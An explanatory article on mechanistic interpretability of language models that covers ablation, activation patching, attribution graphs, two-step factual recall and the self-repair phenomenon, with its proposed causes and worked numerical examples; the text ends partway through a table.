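# Interpretability findings that opened new questions: self-repair, parallel arithmetic, rhyme planning and unfaithful reasoning

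## How researchers look inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. In several of its best-known results about language models, an experiment gave a clear answer and showed that the mechanism was more complicated than researchers had assumed. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues disabled layers that looked important and found that later layers compensated for much of the effect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its researchers set out to show that a model did not plan its rhymes and found that it did.

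### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and produces new tokens one at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

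*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, first from Dallas to Texas and then to the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have seen a similar sentence in training and memorized the answer. Both would produce the same output, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which happened.

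Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. At each token position a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts as a code for the token itself, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the rule for layer *i* as

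r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of its MLP layer ("multi-layer perceptron"). An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each head computes how much weight to put on each earlier position, and these weights are its attention pattern. An MLP layer is a layer of neurons that processes information within one position. In the Dallas prompt the answer has to come out at the last word, "is", so at least one attention head must bring information there from the position of "Dallas".

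After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum if researchers hold the rescaling factor constant. They can therefore split the score for "Austin" into the amounts that each head and MLP layer added.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers ablate a component to find out what the model would do without it, which they can't tell from what the component adds. They replace the component's output while the model runs and see what changes. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros as the replacement, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt drawn from the same set.

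None of these methods removes a component cleanly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, since there is no reason to expect a component's neutral state to be zero. An average may be a value the component never takes on any real prompt. A resampled output is realistic, but it brings in information about the wrong prompt. It also varies from draw to draw, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacement prompts.

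The choice of ablation method can change the measured effect a good deal. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which an ablation can hurt a model. It can delete information that later components needed, which is the effect researchers want to measure, or it can "spoof" those components by feeding them a signal that belongs to a different input or conflicts with the other signals they receive. To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. They tested it on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 11 percent of the damage under zero ablation, 18 percent of that under resample ablation and 33 percent of that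 under mean ablation. By these figures, most of the damage measured by the usual ablations, at least on this task, comes from the replacement value itself. Comparing effect sizes across studies that used different ablations therefore requires some care.

Activation patching gives more control over what the replacement changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. In the Dallas example, the researcher would first run the model on the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and save its internal activity. The researcher would then run the model on the Dallas prompt, but overwrite the output of one component with the saved value. If the logits shift from "Austin" toward "Sacramento", that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The researcher would repeat this second run for every other component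 of interest.

The method does not show how the model handles whatever the two prompts have in common, here the English language and the request for a capital. This helps a researcher isolate one fact, but it can mislead anyone who forgets the limitation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian translation finds where the model keeps track of the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where it processes the landmark.

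The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Putting activity from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether a component is necessary for the answer, while putting activity from the original prompt into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. The two tests can give different results. If either of two components can produce "Austin" on its own, altering just one changes nothing because the other still produces the answer, and a researcher who tests only for necessity will conclude that neither matters.

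### Direct and total effect

McGrath and colleagues use two measures from causal inference to distinguish what a component adds from what the model loses without it. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to a token's logit while all other components keep their original outputs. The total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher alters the component and lets everything after it respond.

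In a made-up example, attention head A adds 3 points to the logit of "Austin" at the last position of the Dallas prompt, a later MLP layer B adds 2, and everything else adds 1. The researcher then sets A's output to zero.

| Situation | Head A | MLP layer B | Everything else | Logit of "Austin" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | – |
| A removed, B kept at its original output | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 (direct effect) |
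| A removed, B depends on A's signal | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 (total effect) |
| A removed, B compensates | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 (total effect) |

The direct effect is 3 whatever B does. If B compensates for the loss of A, which researchers call self-repair, the total effect shrinks to 1, so A looks a third as important in a plain ablation as it does when measured by its direct effect. Without self-repair, one would expect the total effect to be at least 3, because removing A takes away its own contribution and may also take away something later components depend on.

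Only components at the last position can have a direct effect on the next token. Anything the model computes at the position of "Dallas" reaches the answer through an attention head, so it has no direct effect on the answer's logit, even if the answer depends on it entirely.

### From neurons to features

Heads and MLP layers are coarse units. Each takes part in many unrelated behaviours, so a researcher who learns that an MLP layer matters for "Austin" still knows little about what that layer computes. Single neurons are a finer unit, but neurons in language models are typically polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several things with no evident connection. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

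Researchers look for features, which are directions in a model's activity that tend to represent one recognisable concept. They label a feature by reading passages that strongly activate it. Some features respond to a particular word in the input, and others make a particular word more likely in the output. More abstract features are mostly found in the layers between these two kinds.

A transcoder is a trained replacement for a model's MLP layers, built from features of which only a few are active at once. It lets researchers both find features and see what they do. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training minimises the squared error in reconstructing the real MLP outputs plus a penalty on feature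 activity, which keeps most features inactive on any given token. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model, which only approximates the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, their best replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's on half of a varied set of test prompts, after they excluded tokens that the original predicted with high confidence.

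The need for learned features is less certain than it was in 2025. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring an MLP layer's output after the layer had mixed its neurons together. When they measured the neurons before the mixing, and used a better method for scoring each neuron's influence, they got circuits (sets of connected components that carry out one behaviour) about as small as those built from learned features. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the preference for the right verb form in phrases like "The parents are". Researchers can therefore trace a circuit without first training a transcoder, which avoids the errors a transcoder introduces. Not every neuron is easy to interpret, however, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons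 for a person to interpret easily.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. To make one, Ameisen and colleagues first correct the replacement model so that it agrees with the original on that prompt. They add error terms equal to whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and they freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same logits as the original. Because the correction forces this agreement, the agreement isn't evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

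The graph's nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. When the attention patterns and rescaling factors are frozen, the influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activity times a fixed weight between them. If a "Dallas" feature had an activity of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature were 0.5, the connection would have a value of 2. The sum of all the connections into a feature is the input that determines its activity. Each connection between features is a direct effect, which here means that no third feature lies between them, although an attention head may still carry the signal from one position to another.

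The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes and connections that most influence the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20 percent. Hundreds of nodes usually remain, so researchers group features that have related meanings and play similar roles, and treat each group as one node. Which features count as similar depends on the prompt. For example, one of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas, but the legal meaning is irrelevant to the question, so researchers group it with the other Texas features.

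Pruning and grouping greatly simplify a graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes two versions of the graph for the Dallas prompt in Gemma, a family of open models from Google. One had 1,182 features at the study's pruning threshold, and the other, a public version curated by a person, had 22 features in five named groups. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that the work takes one to two hours per graph by hand, so they had another language model do the grouping.

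A graph also covers only the prompt that produced it. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors make this point in a 2025 review of the method, comparing the graphs to execution traces, which record a single run of a program step by step. A graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but not directly how it stores facts in general.

A graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by steering, which means strengthening or suppressing a group of features while the original model runs. The edit changes what those features write to the residual stream over a chosen range of layers, which affects the layers after that range. Some of the resulting shifts in other features follow automatically from the way the edit works, so Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's output.

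### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The graph for the Dallas prompt contains the two steps a person would take. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital", because it promotes the names of capital cities. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both activate a "say Austin" group, which raises the logit of "Austin".

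Steering experiments supported this. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capital of some other state. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

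In the most telling test, Lindsey and colleagues swapped one state for another inside the model. They first ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with California where Texas had been. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from the Oakland run, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would not be expected to have this effect if the model had merely stored "Austin" as the ending of a familiar sentence, so the intermediate step of identifying the state plays a real part in the answer. Similar swaps with places that are not US states also worked, although some needed a stronger intervention.

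Other models show the same intermediate step. Arora and colleagues traced the prompt through the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and found 257 influential neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand. The 23 fell into six groups that matched the ones in Claude, and steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions of the Dallas type, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country, and tested them on the small open model Gemma-2-2B. Their automatic grouping method found features for the middle step in 97 questions and missed them in two of the other three. Suppressing the middle step made the correct answer less probable, and doubling it made the answer more probable.

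Claude 3.5 Haiku does reason in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, but the graph for the model also shows direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut. Anthropic's summary for general readers leaves out the shortcut and describes the model as combining facts instead of repeating a memorised response, which oversimplifies the evidence.

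The swap left the "Dallas" features alone, so the shortcut presumably still favoured "Austin" when the model answered "Sacramento", and the route through the state was strong enough to outweigh it. But the experimenters chose the strength of the intervention, and a result under a strong intervention does not show how much each route contributes when the model runs normally.

Lindsey and colleagues report parallel mechanisms of this kind in almost every prompt they studied. Some compete, as when one set of features promotes complying with a harmful request and another promotes refusing it. Others promote the same output. When the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one path starts from the player's name and another starts from the word "sport" and promotes sports in general. Suppressing the features in either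 path had a large effect on the logit of "basketball" and a comparatively small effect on the features in the other path.

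## Self-repair: what happens when a component is removed

Both paths to "basketball" operate when the model runs normally. Self-repair is a kind of redundancy that appears only after researchers ablate a component, when later components make up for part of what it contributed.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time. Their main measure of performance was the logit difference between the two names, which averaged 3.56.

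A model can solve the task with a simple procedure of finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues traced a circuit that roughly follows this procedure, made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has occurred before. Four S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) bring this information to the last position, where it reduces later heads' attention to "John". Three name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

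Wang and colleagues found the name movers by working back from the output. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits without passing through other heads. This measures the head's direct effect. The three name movers raised the logit difference most, while two other heads lowered it. These negative name movers also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that they keep the model from being too confident, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

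To check whether they had missed any other heads with the same function, the researchers knocked out all three name movers at once. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but unrelated names. This kept the information about grammar but removed the identity of the names. The logit difference dropped by only 5 percent.

When Wang and colleagues measured the direct effects again in the damaged model, the negative name movers were writing less against "Mary", and one of them had begun to write in its favour. Several heads that had added a little to the logit difference were now the main contributors. The researchers selected eight of these, a number that depends on an arbitrary cutoff, and called them backup name mover heads. Four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours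 "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

The backup heads also affect how to judge an explanation of the model. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads reproduced the intact model's logit difference about as well as the full circuit did. But when the researchers knocked out classes of heads, such as the name movers, in both the smaller circuit and the model, the model did much better. They therefore added a criterion called completeness, which requires a circuit to match the model even after the same heads are removed from both. Their own 26-head circuit did not fully meet it. A worst-case search found a set of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 logits apart, which is 87 percent of the original logit difference.

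Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested whether the backup heads are responsible for the repair. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they repeated the removal but held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact run, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backup heads do part of the repair. That drop is only about half of the 1.11 rise in the heads' direct effect, which suggests that other components respond when the backup heads cannot.

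The response also depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disturbed. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do about as much damage, the backup heads did not stand out.

As a group, these heads already added 0.57 in the intact model, so "backup", which suggests a part that sits idle until needed, isn't quite the right name for them. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further and argue that the apparent repair comes from counterweights, components that already oppose the removed signal in the intact model.

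### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues encountered the same problem in a much larger model while trying to automate ablation studies. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each attention and MLP layer on each prompt, they measured the layer's direct effect on the model's top token, then the total effect of resample-ablating the whole layer.

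Ablating a layer can also remove information that later layers use, so the researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. Instead, the direct effect was larger for most layers and prompts. Outside the late layers, the two measures were also poorly correlated, so a layer's direct effect was a poor guide to how much removing it would change the output.

To find what compensated for an ablated layer, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every layer before and after the ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They concede that the name is inexact because sometimes only one head grows in importance, and the increase usually makes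 up for only part of the loss.

The MLP layers responded differently. In the intact model, many late MLP layers lowered the top token's logit, but they lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was removed. McGrath and colleagues call the original lowering "erasure" because a later layer partly cancels what an earlier one wrote.

They use a toy model to show that either response can hide the effect of an ablation. Let *u* be a signal in the prompt and *x* a component that passes it on, so that *x* = *u* in the intact model. The output *y* is the sum of *x* and a later component's response *f*:

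y = x + f(x, u)

They then ask what *f* would have to be for *y* to stay the same when a researcher sets *x* to zero. Two simple functions work:

- Erasure: f = −x
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

With a signal of *u* = 3, the values are as follows.

| Case | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, x ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
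| Self-repair, x ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The ablation shows no effect in either case, but for different reasons. Under erasure, the later component was already cancelling *x*, so *x* made no net difference to the output. Under self-repair, *x* did produce the output, and the later component replaced it after the ablation.

Real layers show partial versions of both. If an attention layer adds 3 to a logit and a later MLP layer subtracts 2 in response, ablating the attention layer lowers the logit by only 1, because the subtraction disappears too. Later studies also count this as self-repair, although no new component has become active.

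Across the full set of prompts, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in direct effect in the later layers and compared the sum with the direct effect of the ablated layer. The relationship was strongest for attention layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92 percent of the variance. This measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss it restored. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the later changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At every layer past 13, the compensation was incomplete on average. Ablating early layers did a lot of damage, but those layers had almost no direct effect to restore, and the last layers had few layers after them to respond.

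The source of the compensation also changed with depth. Attention layers contributed considerably after ablations early in the network. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less. The 92 percent figure, the paper's cleanest result, therefore mostly reflects reduced erasure rather than a later attention layer contributing more, the behavior that gave the Hydra effect its name.

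### The dropout explanation

Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. A network trained this way does better if it doesn't depend on any single part, so one would expect it to develop backup heads.

Chinchilla 7B was trained without any form of dropout and still showed self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, reports that this head's behaviour also occurs in models trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues describe the dropout hypothesis as disproved. They are right if the hypothesis is that self-repair requires dropout, but dropout could still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2.

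Some evidence suggests that dropout may even work against one form of compensation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other during normal use in five of seven model families. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and the researchers tentatively link the lack of cancellation in these models to dropout.

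### Single heads on ordinary text

Both early studies used narrow sets of prompts, and removing an entire layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated attention heads one at a time on The Pile, a large collection of general text. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using a million tokens for most of them. At each position they looked at the logit of the token that actually came next, and they defined

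self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in that logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. They used resample ablation with unrelated text, which brings the head's direct effect close to zero, so ΔDE is roughly the original direct effect with a minus sign.

In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it changes the logit by −0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later changes made up for 60 percent of the loss. If the logit had fallen by the full 0.5, self-repair would be zero. If it had risen by 0.1, self-repair would be 0.6, more than the head's direct effect. If it had fallen by 0.7, self-repair would be −0.2, which they treat as "downstream breakage", meaning that later components did worse because the head was missing.

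A head typically has a large direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so Rushing and Nanda compared models on the 2 percent of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across model sizes and families. The repair usually left a small but noticeable loss. It occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No attention or MLP layer follows these heads, so part of the repair must come from the final rescaling of the residual stream.

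Self-repair varied widely around the averages. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's whole direct effect on another, so that removing the head raised the correct token's logit. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that bore no clear relation to the effects of removing it. Rushing and Nanda had thought that the poor correlation in the Hydra study might come from ablating whole layers, but it persisted when they ablated single heads. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have one clear mechanism or follow simple rules.

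Even an average percentage of repair is hard to calculate, because dividing by a head's direct effect on a token gives enormous values when that effect is close to zero, and these values dominate the average. The 70 percent from the Hydra study is best read as a figure for certain layers of one model on factual prompts, not as a general rate of repair.

### Model size and exceptions

Model size seems to explain some of the variation, at least on one task. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, on the Mary and John sentences. In each model they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove roughly 0.8 logits of direct effect, then measured how far the logit difference fell on 2,000 new prompts. The shares in the last column are calculated from their figures.

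| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 (a rise) | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 (a rise) | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 (a rise) | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models did slightly better on average after the damage than before it, while the three larger ones recovered less than half of the loss. A separate comparison at 0.5 logits showed a similar pattern. The smallest model recovered fully, while the largest had a lasting loss of about 0.38 logits.

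The largest models still respond in ways that protect the answer. When Gupta and colleagues kept the most responsive heads of the 12B model from changing their output, the loss grew by about 0.30 logits. The response in large models may involve more heads, some of which work against each other, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this. We also can't conclude that repair simply fades with size, because Chinchilla 7B, about as large as Pythia 6.9B, restored about 70 percent on a different task and with a different kind of ablation.

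Some behaviours may have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to find a backup for the circuits that represent whether something is alive. After removing the original circuit from each of four models, the researchers repeated their circuit search on the remaining connections and recovered almost nothing. They note that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

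The evidence on induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text, is mixed. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that models do not repair the loss of these heads, but did not test this systematically. Gong and colleagues looked for heads that become more important after such a loss. In all eight models they tried besides GPT-2, adding the heads they found made the circuit more complete than adding random heads did.

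### Why would a model have spare parts?

A language model in normal use never loses a layer or a head. McGrath and colleagues point out that robustness to such a loss therefore looks like a waste of parameters that could have improved the model's predictions. They suggest that the benefit might come during training. If training updates occasionally break a component, a kind of "natural dropout", redundancy would limit the damage. They label this a conjecture, and confirming it would require direct evidence that components do break in this way.

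Rushing and Nanda discuss a different idea, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. Several heads can do the same job, and the first to receive the signal does it and marks it as done. If a researcher removes that head, the signal remains and a later head responds to it.

Some of the evidence on name movers fits this account. On general text, the backup heads sometimes move names in an intact model. They also do this on the Mary and John sentences when researchers feed them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. If this account is right, the backup heads are useful on other text rather than existing only as replacements. But Rushing and Nanda list evidence against the hypothesis as a general description of language models. The S-inhibition heads, for instance,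 belong to a chain of specialised steps that other layers could not easily take over.

A third possibility is that training never selected for robustness. An ablation can put a model into an internal state that no real text would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent repair may be a side effect of this. They had at first assumed that self-repair was a purposeful mechanism, but changed their minds about at least part of the effect when they traced it to the final rescaling. Erasure and counterweights fit the same explanation, since both are present before anyone removes a component. This would resolve the puzzle about wasted backups, but it wouldn't explain why a model trained to predict text develops components that oppose one another. *Copy Suppression* examined one such head in detail and left that question open.

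## What causes self-repair

The best understood cause of self-repair is normalisation, the final rescaling of the residual stream. Because of this rescaling, removing a component can raise the logits that the rest of the model produces, even if no other component changes its output. Normalisation accounts for only part of self-repair. The main disagreement about the rest is whether later components start doing something new after the removal or were already counteracting the removed component.

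### Normalisation

Before a transformer computes the logits, it divides the residual stream by a scaling factor proportional to the stream's length as a vector. If an ablation shortens the stream, this factor falls, so everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

Rushing and Nanda work out the size of this effect for a head with no layers after it. Let R be a token's score before the division, so that its logit is R/S. The ablation changes R by some amount D and replaces S with S′. The new logit is (R + D)/S′, which equals (S/S′) × (R/S + D/S). Since D/S is the change in the head's direct effect, ΔDE, subtracting the old logit gives

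Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term is the boost to the existing logit, and the second is the loss of the head's own contribution, slightly enlarged. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The boost is 0.2 and the loss is 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2 percent change in scale makes up for nearly 40 percent of the loss. The rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which widens the gaps between them and so changes the probabilities.

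Ablating a head that promotes the right token tends to shorten the stream because other components are usually promoting the same token. The head's output therefore points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. If the stream has a length of 10.2 and the head supplies 0.2 of that, removing the head leaves 10, and S/S′ is 1.02. A replacement taken from unrelated text will probably point in a different direction. If it had a length of 0.2 and lay at a right angle to the remaining stream, it would lengthen the stream only from 10 to 10.002.

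Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. The scaling factor decreased for 91 percent of these tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Only the rescaling comes after this layer. Zero-ablating another head in the layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been promoting the token.

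The paper estimates that, across several models, normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect in many layers. It treats this figure as a rough indication. The figure also depends on the data processing, which kept only the tokens with the highest direct effects and capped each token's share between 0 and 100 percent. On many tokens the boost from normalisation was larger than the head's whole direct effect, so an average of 30 percent could also mean that normalisation fully offsets the loss on about 30 percent of tokens and does little on the others. Elsewhere the paper describes the 30 percent as a share of self-repair, although it was calculated as a share of the head's direct effect.

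### Release of erasure

A second cause is that late MLP layers cancel part of an earlier layer's output, as McGrath and colleagues observed. Suppose component P adds *x* to a logit, and a later component N responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Ablating P also stops N's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x* and the self-repair is 0.7*x*.

This works only if N responds to P. If some earlier component drove both, ablating P would not change N's subtraction, and the logit would fall by the full *x*.

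Rushing and Nanda traced the effect to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M and examined the tokens on which that layer compensated most. On most of these tokens, the neuron that contributed most to the repair had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so this erasure was visible only in individual neurons.

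A few neurons can account for much of the repair. Each MLP layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in that model. On over 40 percent of the tokens they examined, the most responsive neuron in the final layer made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect. But the responsive neurons differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 percent of tokens.

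Erasure explains only part of what happens inside an MLP layer. Rushing and Nanda suspect that roughly 40 percent of the final layer's neurons also change slightly after an ablation, some up and some down, and that these changes largely cancel. In three of the four models they examined this way, the neurons that repaired most had typically been erasing. In Llama-7B, the largest of the four, this was true only of the top neuron.

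Attention heads can also erase part of a prediction. The negative name mover that McDougall and colleagues studied in *Copy Suppression* lowers the logit of a token the model is already predicting, if that token has appeared earlier in the text. Ablating the heads that promote the token weakens the prediction, so the negative name mover suppresses it less. This explains part of the self-repair Wang and colleagues saw when they ablated the name movers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger and newer model, also has late features that lower the logit of the token it is about to produce.

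### Why the capacity might exist

Normalisation and erasure explain how a loss shrinks, but not why training produces models that behave this way. The two main proposed reasons, iterative inference and "natural dropout", are conjectures.

If iterative inference is right and a head's output signals that its task is complete, the head should have a smaller direct effect when it reads that output. Rushing and Nanda tested this by adding a head's output to the residual stream that the head reads. The direct effect of one head in GPT-2 Medium fell, and it fell further when they added three or five times the output. Other heads had a larger direct effect after reading their own output, which the hypothesis does not predict. The experiment shows that some heads respond to a signal that their task is complete, but not that models work this way in general.

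McGrath and colleagues also mention superposition, the sharing of neurons among concepts, as a possible cause. They did not test this idea, and natural dropout still lacks direct evidence too. Ahmad and colleagues offer some evidence about when self-repair develops. They compared four chat models with earlier versions that had not yet gone through instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. The same components compensated in both versions, so whatever produces self-repair operates while a model is learning to predict text.

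### The dose scale

Ahmad and colleagues argue that counterweights already at work in the intact model are the only explanation for self-repair. Comparing an intact model with an ablated one isn't enough to test this, because a component that switches on after damage can look identical to one that merely stops opposing what was removed.

The researchers therefore varied the damage gradually. They asked Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured the margin, the average logit of the right answer's tokens ("true", "True" and so on) minus that of the wrong answer's. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons whose activity differed sharply between true and false statements. Replacing the core's activity with its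 value on the partner statement cut the margin by 53 to 57 percent.

The dose λ expresses any replacement as a position between those two values. If a core neuron's activity is *a* on the statement in question, and *m* is the midpoint between *a* and its activity on the partner, then replacing the activity with *v* amounts to a dose of

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the partner statement.

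An invented neuron has an activity of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Zero ablation on the true statement gives a dose of (0 − 3)/(5 − 3) = −1.5, which more than reverses the signal. On the false statement, it gives a dose of (0 − 3)/(1 − 3) = +1.5, which strengthens the signal. Zero ablation does not delete the signal in either case.

The other standard methods have similar problems. Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average if the prompts are balanced, but the dose can be very large when the neuron's activity barely differs between the two statements in a pair. It reached a magnitude of 5.1 in Ahmad and colleagues' data. With resample ablation using prompts from the same task, the dose is roughly equally likely to be near +1, which changes almost nothing, or near −1, which is a full swap.

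### A straight line or a switch

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit contributed to the margin. The units were mostly single neurons, along with some individual directions in the output of attention heads and MLP layers. To measure a unit's contribution, they replaced its activity with the value it takes on the partner statement at the corresponding dose and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. A positive contribution means that the unit supports the right answer, and a negative one means that it works against it. The proposed law is

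E(λ) = own + γλ

where E is the unit's contribution, *own* is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight. One with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

Suppose a counterweight has an *own* value of −0.2 and a slope of −0.6. The table compares it with a hypothetical switch that is unaffected by the core until the core's signal is gone.

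| Dose λ | Core's signal | Counterweight's contribution | Switch's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | intact | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| +½ | halved | −0.5 | −0.8 |
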